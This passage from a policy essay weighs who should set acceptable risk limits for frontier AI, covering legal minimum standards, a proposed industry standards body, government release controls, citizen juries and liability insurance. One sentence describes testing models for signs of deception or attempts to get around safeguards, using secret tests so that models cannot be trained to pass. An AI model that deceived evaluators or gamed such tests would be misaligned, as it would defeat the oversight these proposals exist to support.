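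A reviewer can also ask whether the limit makes sense. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that several company leaders endorsed closer inspection in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make frontier developers embed such evaluators. Elon Musk wants American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release.

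An evaluator who works inside the company could see how its analysts arrived at a risk of 0.47% and whether they had slightly lowered every factor. That would improve the estimate of *r* but give the evaluator no power over *L*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour, and that companies also need a duty to fix the deficiencies testers find. Even that duty depends on a limit. If a model poses a 4% risk and the developer's own criterion allows 10%, the evaluator has no deficiency to report.

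### A legal minimum

A legal minimum safety standard is a form of bounded deferral in which the state sets the outer limit. A risk ceiling of 0.5% a year would stop the developer with the 4% model but wouldn't affect a developer that keeps to 0.1%. It would also reduce some of the pressure to compromise on safety, because a careful company would know that its rivals couldn't legally exceed 0.5% either.

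*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes something close to an externally set threshold for frontier developers. A federal regulator would set minimum standards that reflect best practice and could never be lowered. If the standards were inadequate to address an imminent threat, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. Such standards could require better tests and stronger safeguards without specifying how much risk may remain.

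The rule that standards never fall would keep companies from lobbying for looser ones whenever competition increases. But regulators can learn that a standard is too strict as well as too loose. Suppose a standard requires a filter that turns out to block mostly harmless questions from biology students. Under a literal reading of the blueprint, the regulator couldn't drop the filter without replacing it with something equally strict. A regulator that can't undo a mistake may also hesitate to write a strict rule. The regulator would also have to tighten the limit for each company as more developers joined, since limiting each company's risk doesn't cap the total risk.

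### An industry body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scores above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". The developer would share such a model up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually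 write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

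Hassabis explains only one of the two thresholds the scheme needs, the benchmark scores the body uses to choose which models to test. He doesn't explain what result would count as a pass, or how much danger a model that passes may still pose.

Other chief executives preferred different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could, from its first day, block a release, while Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The FINRA model initially made the most progress in Washington. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that the White House was reviewing a plan based on that model within days of Hassabis's essay.

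That plan stalled, and the companies carried on without the government:

- On 14 September, Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.
- On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
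- On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

By early December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not announced the launch of their proposed standards body, which has the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. The authority would support outside testing before release, write incident-reporting rules, accredit auditors, and settle how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they didn't expect to include Meta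 or many developers of open models in the first round.

The companies have kept FINRA's funding model but dropped much of what makes FINRA effective. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a federal agency can overrule it. The new authority's enforcement powers are still undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A member that failed a test might resign. The most risk-tolerant developer determines how much risk the public faces, and a body that leaves out some of the leading developers may not bind that developer.

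The authority could still help by defining the words in existing promises. OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rates its risks as "low" or "very low". If such words meant the same thing for every member, outsiders could at least compare members' promises.

### Control over releases without a published standard

The US government moved towards licensing AI models on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, although the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These agencies would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier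 model", and design a voluntary framework through which the government could examine such models up to 30 days before release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the US, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities". Axios describes two and a half weeks of negotiation with no established rules or protocol. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Government adopted export control directive*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

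On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it objected to making this "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released the models generally in July, after talks and testing with the Commerce Department.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product won't treat the next request as voluntary. A White House official disagreed, telling CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according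 to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Conner's label fits the effect, since two leading developers held back models until the government was satisfied. But an ordinary licensing system also has a published standard, an application procedure, reasons for refusal and a right of appeal, and the companies had none of these in June. The legal basis is also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit for access to a model's outputs. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

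The main objection to licensing is that a government can use its veto for other purposes, and secrecy strengthens that objection. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including over what models may output. Conner gives the example of a president who lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. He would keep a temporary power to restrict models but write it into law, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would likewise build free-speech protections into any licensing regime, whether or not courts decide that a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are speech.

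A published limit would also help a company challenge the refusal of a licence. If the limit were 0.1% and the company had met it, the company could present that as evidence in court.

### A judgement in new hands

None of these schemes specifies how much risk is acceptable. Hassabis offers benchmark scores, which are capability thresholds. The classified test also measures capability, and it determines which models the government examines, not which are safe enough. The June order against Anthropic must have rested on some view of what was too dangerous, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell what that view was. In each case, the decision about *L* passes from the developer to somebody else but is still not written down.

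Moving the decision to an outside body can still reduce the risk. In the earlier example of ten developers with tolerances between 0 and 2%, a model with a 1.7% risk had an 80% chance of release. If a single body with a tolerance from the same range decided for all ten, the chance would fall to 15%. This works even if the body is no wiser than the developers, but it must be the sole decision-maker, which it can't be if companies can leave or ignore it.

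The same arithmetic shows the drawback of a single decision. If a valuable model had a risk of only 0.3%, a single body would refuse to release it 15% of the time, while ten developers deciding separately would almost never all refuse. If that body makes a mistake, nobody else can correct it by acting differently.

### Asking the people exposed

Expertise doesn't entitle a board of scientists to choose *L*, so some of the authority has to come from elsewhere, such as a survey. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of traffic accidents. Some judged self-driving cars and others human-driven cars, so the researchers could compare the accident rates that equal shares of each group would accept. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. To be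 broadly acceptable to half the respondents, they had to cut the current risk about a hundredfold.

Those two answers correspond to HSE's distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk. A regulator that asked only one of the questions could get a limit more than 20 times looser or stricter than if it had asked the other. Road accidents are also familiar, whereas people have much less basis for judging whether they would accept a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic when a questionnaire asks them.

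Citizens' assemblies and juries give a small, roughly representative group time to learn about an issue. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two five-day juries in Britain with 18 people each. The jurors compared three AI systems, some more accurate and some easier to explain, in four situations. They preferred accuracy in the two medical situations but gave explanations at least as much weight in the other two. Ordinary people could evidently handle a difficult trade-off and reach different answers for different uses, which a framework with a single rule doesn't allow.

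The jury had only 36 members, and the organisers chose the options. The jurors picked among systems and never had to name the highest error rate they would permit. A jury on triage could do that. It might hear from emergency doctors and families of missed patients, learn how each limit would affect waiting times, and then vote for a limit of 1, 2 or 5 misses in 1,000. For catastrophic risks, the harder problem is whom to invite, because a jury in Manchester has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in Lagos.

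### Pricing the risk instead

Liability can produce a threshold without anyone writing one down. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it gains from every safeguard that costs less than the compensation it saves, and it stops when the next one costs more. Whatever risk remains at that point is, in effect, the acceptable level. In symbols, a safeguard that lowers the yearly probability of harm by Δ*p* is worth buying if

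*c* < Δ*p* × *H*

where *c* is its yearly cost and *H* is the harm in money.

A company can't pay out more than its assets, *A*, so when *H* exceeds *A*, the condition becomes *c* < Δ*p* × *A*. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves the public an expected $1 billion a year, which makes it well worth the cost. But a company with $100 billion in assets saves only $100 million a year in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

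Compulsory insurance can help with smaller harms. An insurer that pays for missed patients will want to know how many there are, and will charge Hospital A more than Hospital B if A's model misses more. It can also refuse cover, which gives a veto to somebody with money at stake. For the catastrophe, however, insurance has the same limit as liability. If the policy pays out at most $20 billion, the safeguard cuts the insurer's expected bill by $20 million a year, so the insurer won't give a discount anywhere near $300 million. The insurer also has little past experience to base a price on, and a shared flaw could bring claims from many customers at once.

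The nuclear industry reached the limits of liability insurance decades ago. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but it also caps their total liability. The US doesn't rely on premiums alone to decide how safe reactors should be, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also sets safety requirements.

### Capture, conflicting limits and expertise

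Large companies may shape an outside limit to suit themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that former government evaluators and other experts saw the September campaign partly as the companies' attempt to set the terms of their own oversight before selling shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, which can be true even if those experts are right. 李 reports a more specific worry, that the new authority could become a barrier to entry for developers of open models.

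Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom used to be NIST's chief AI adviser, propose that AI companies should not fund the work of defining what "safe" means. Companies would instead fund shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together, for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues add that FINRA's rule giving public members a majority hasn't ended concern about its board, because those members can develop conflicts of interest. Supporters of outside limits can reply more simply that a company that writes its own threshold doesn't need to influence an outside body to get the limit it wants.

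National limits may also conflict. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes separate efforts by the G7, the EU, the US and the UN as "a cacophony rather than solutions". If the US allowed a yearly risk of 1% and the EU only 0.1%, a developer whose model carried a 0.5% risk could sell it in the US but not in the EU. Europeans would go without the model's benefits but would still be exposed if it led to an epidemic.

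One response is to agree on measurement first. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project to turn international standards into common assessment criteria, so that countries can trust one another's results. That would let the EU accept an American estimate of *r* while keeping its own *L*, which is enough for triage models. For a risk that crosses borders, governments would have to agree on *L* too. Stan reports that the EU and 21 countries asked in September for international oversight of the most advanced models. That request is still far from an agreement on the value of *L*.

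Regulators may also lack the skill to judge what companies show them. Nguyen and colleagues write that expertise has moved into the private sector and that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found it unclear what to standardise, when to do it, and who should do it. Nguyen and colleagues propose creating a profession of evaluators, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules against conflicts of interest.

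They would also have the body certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result goes out of date as soon as a model changes. This is sensible advice about measurement, but certifying processes could bring back the problem the body was meant to solve, since ISO/IEC 42001 also certifies processes and both hospitals passed.

The shortage of experts is a better reason to delay testing than to let companies set the limit. Staff need rare skills to test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but not to decide that a 4% yearly chance of mass deaths is too high.
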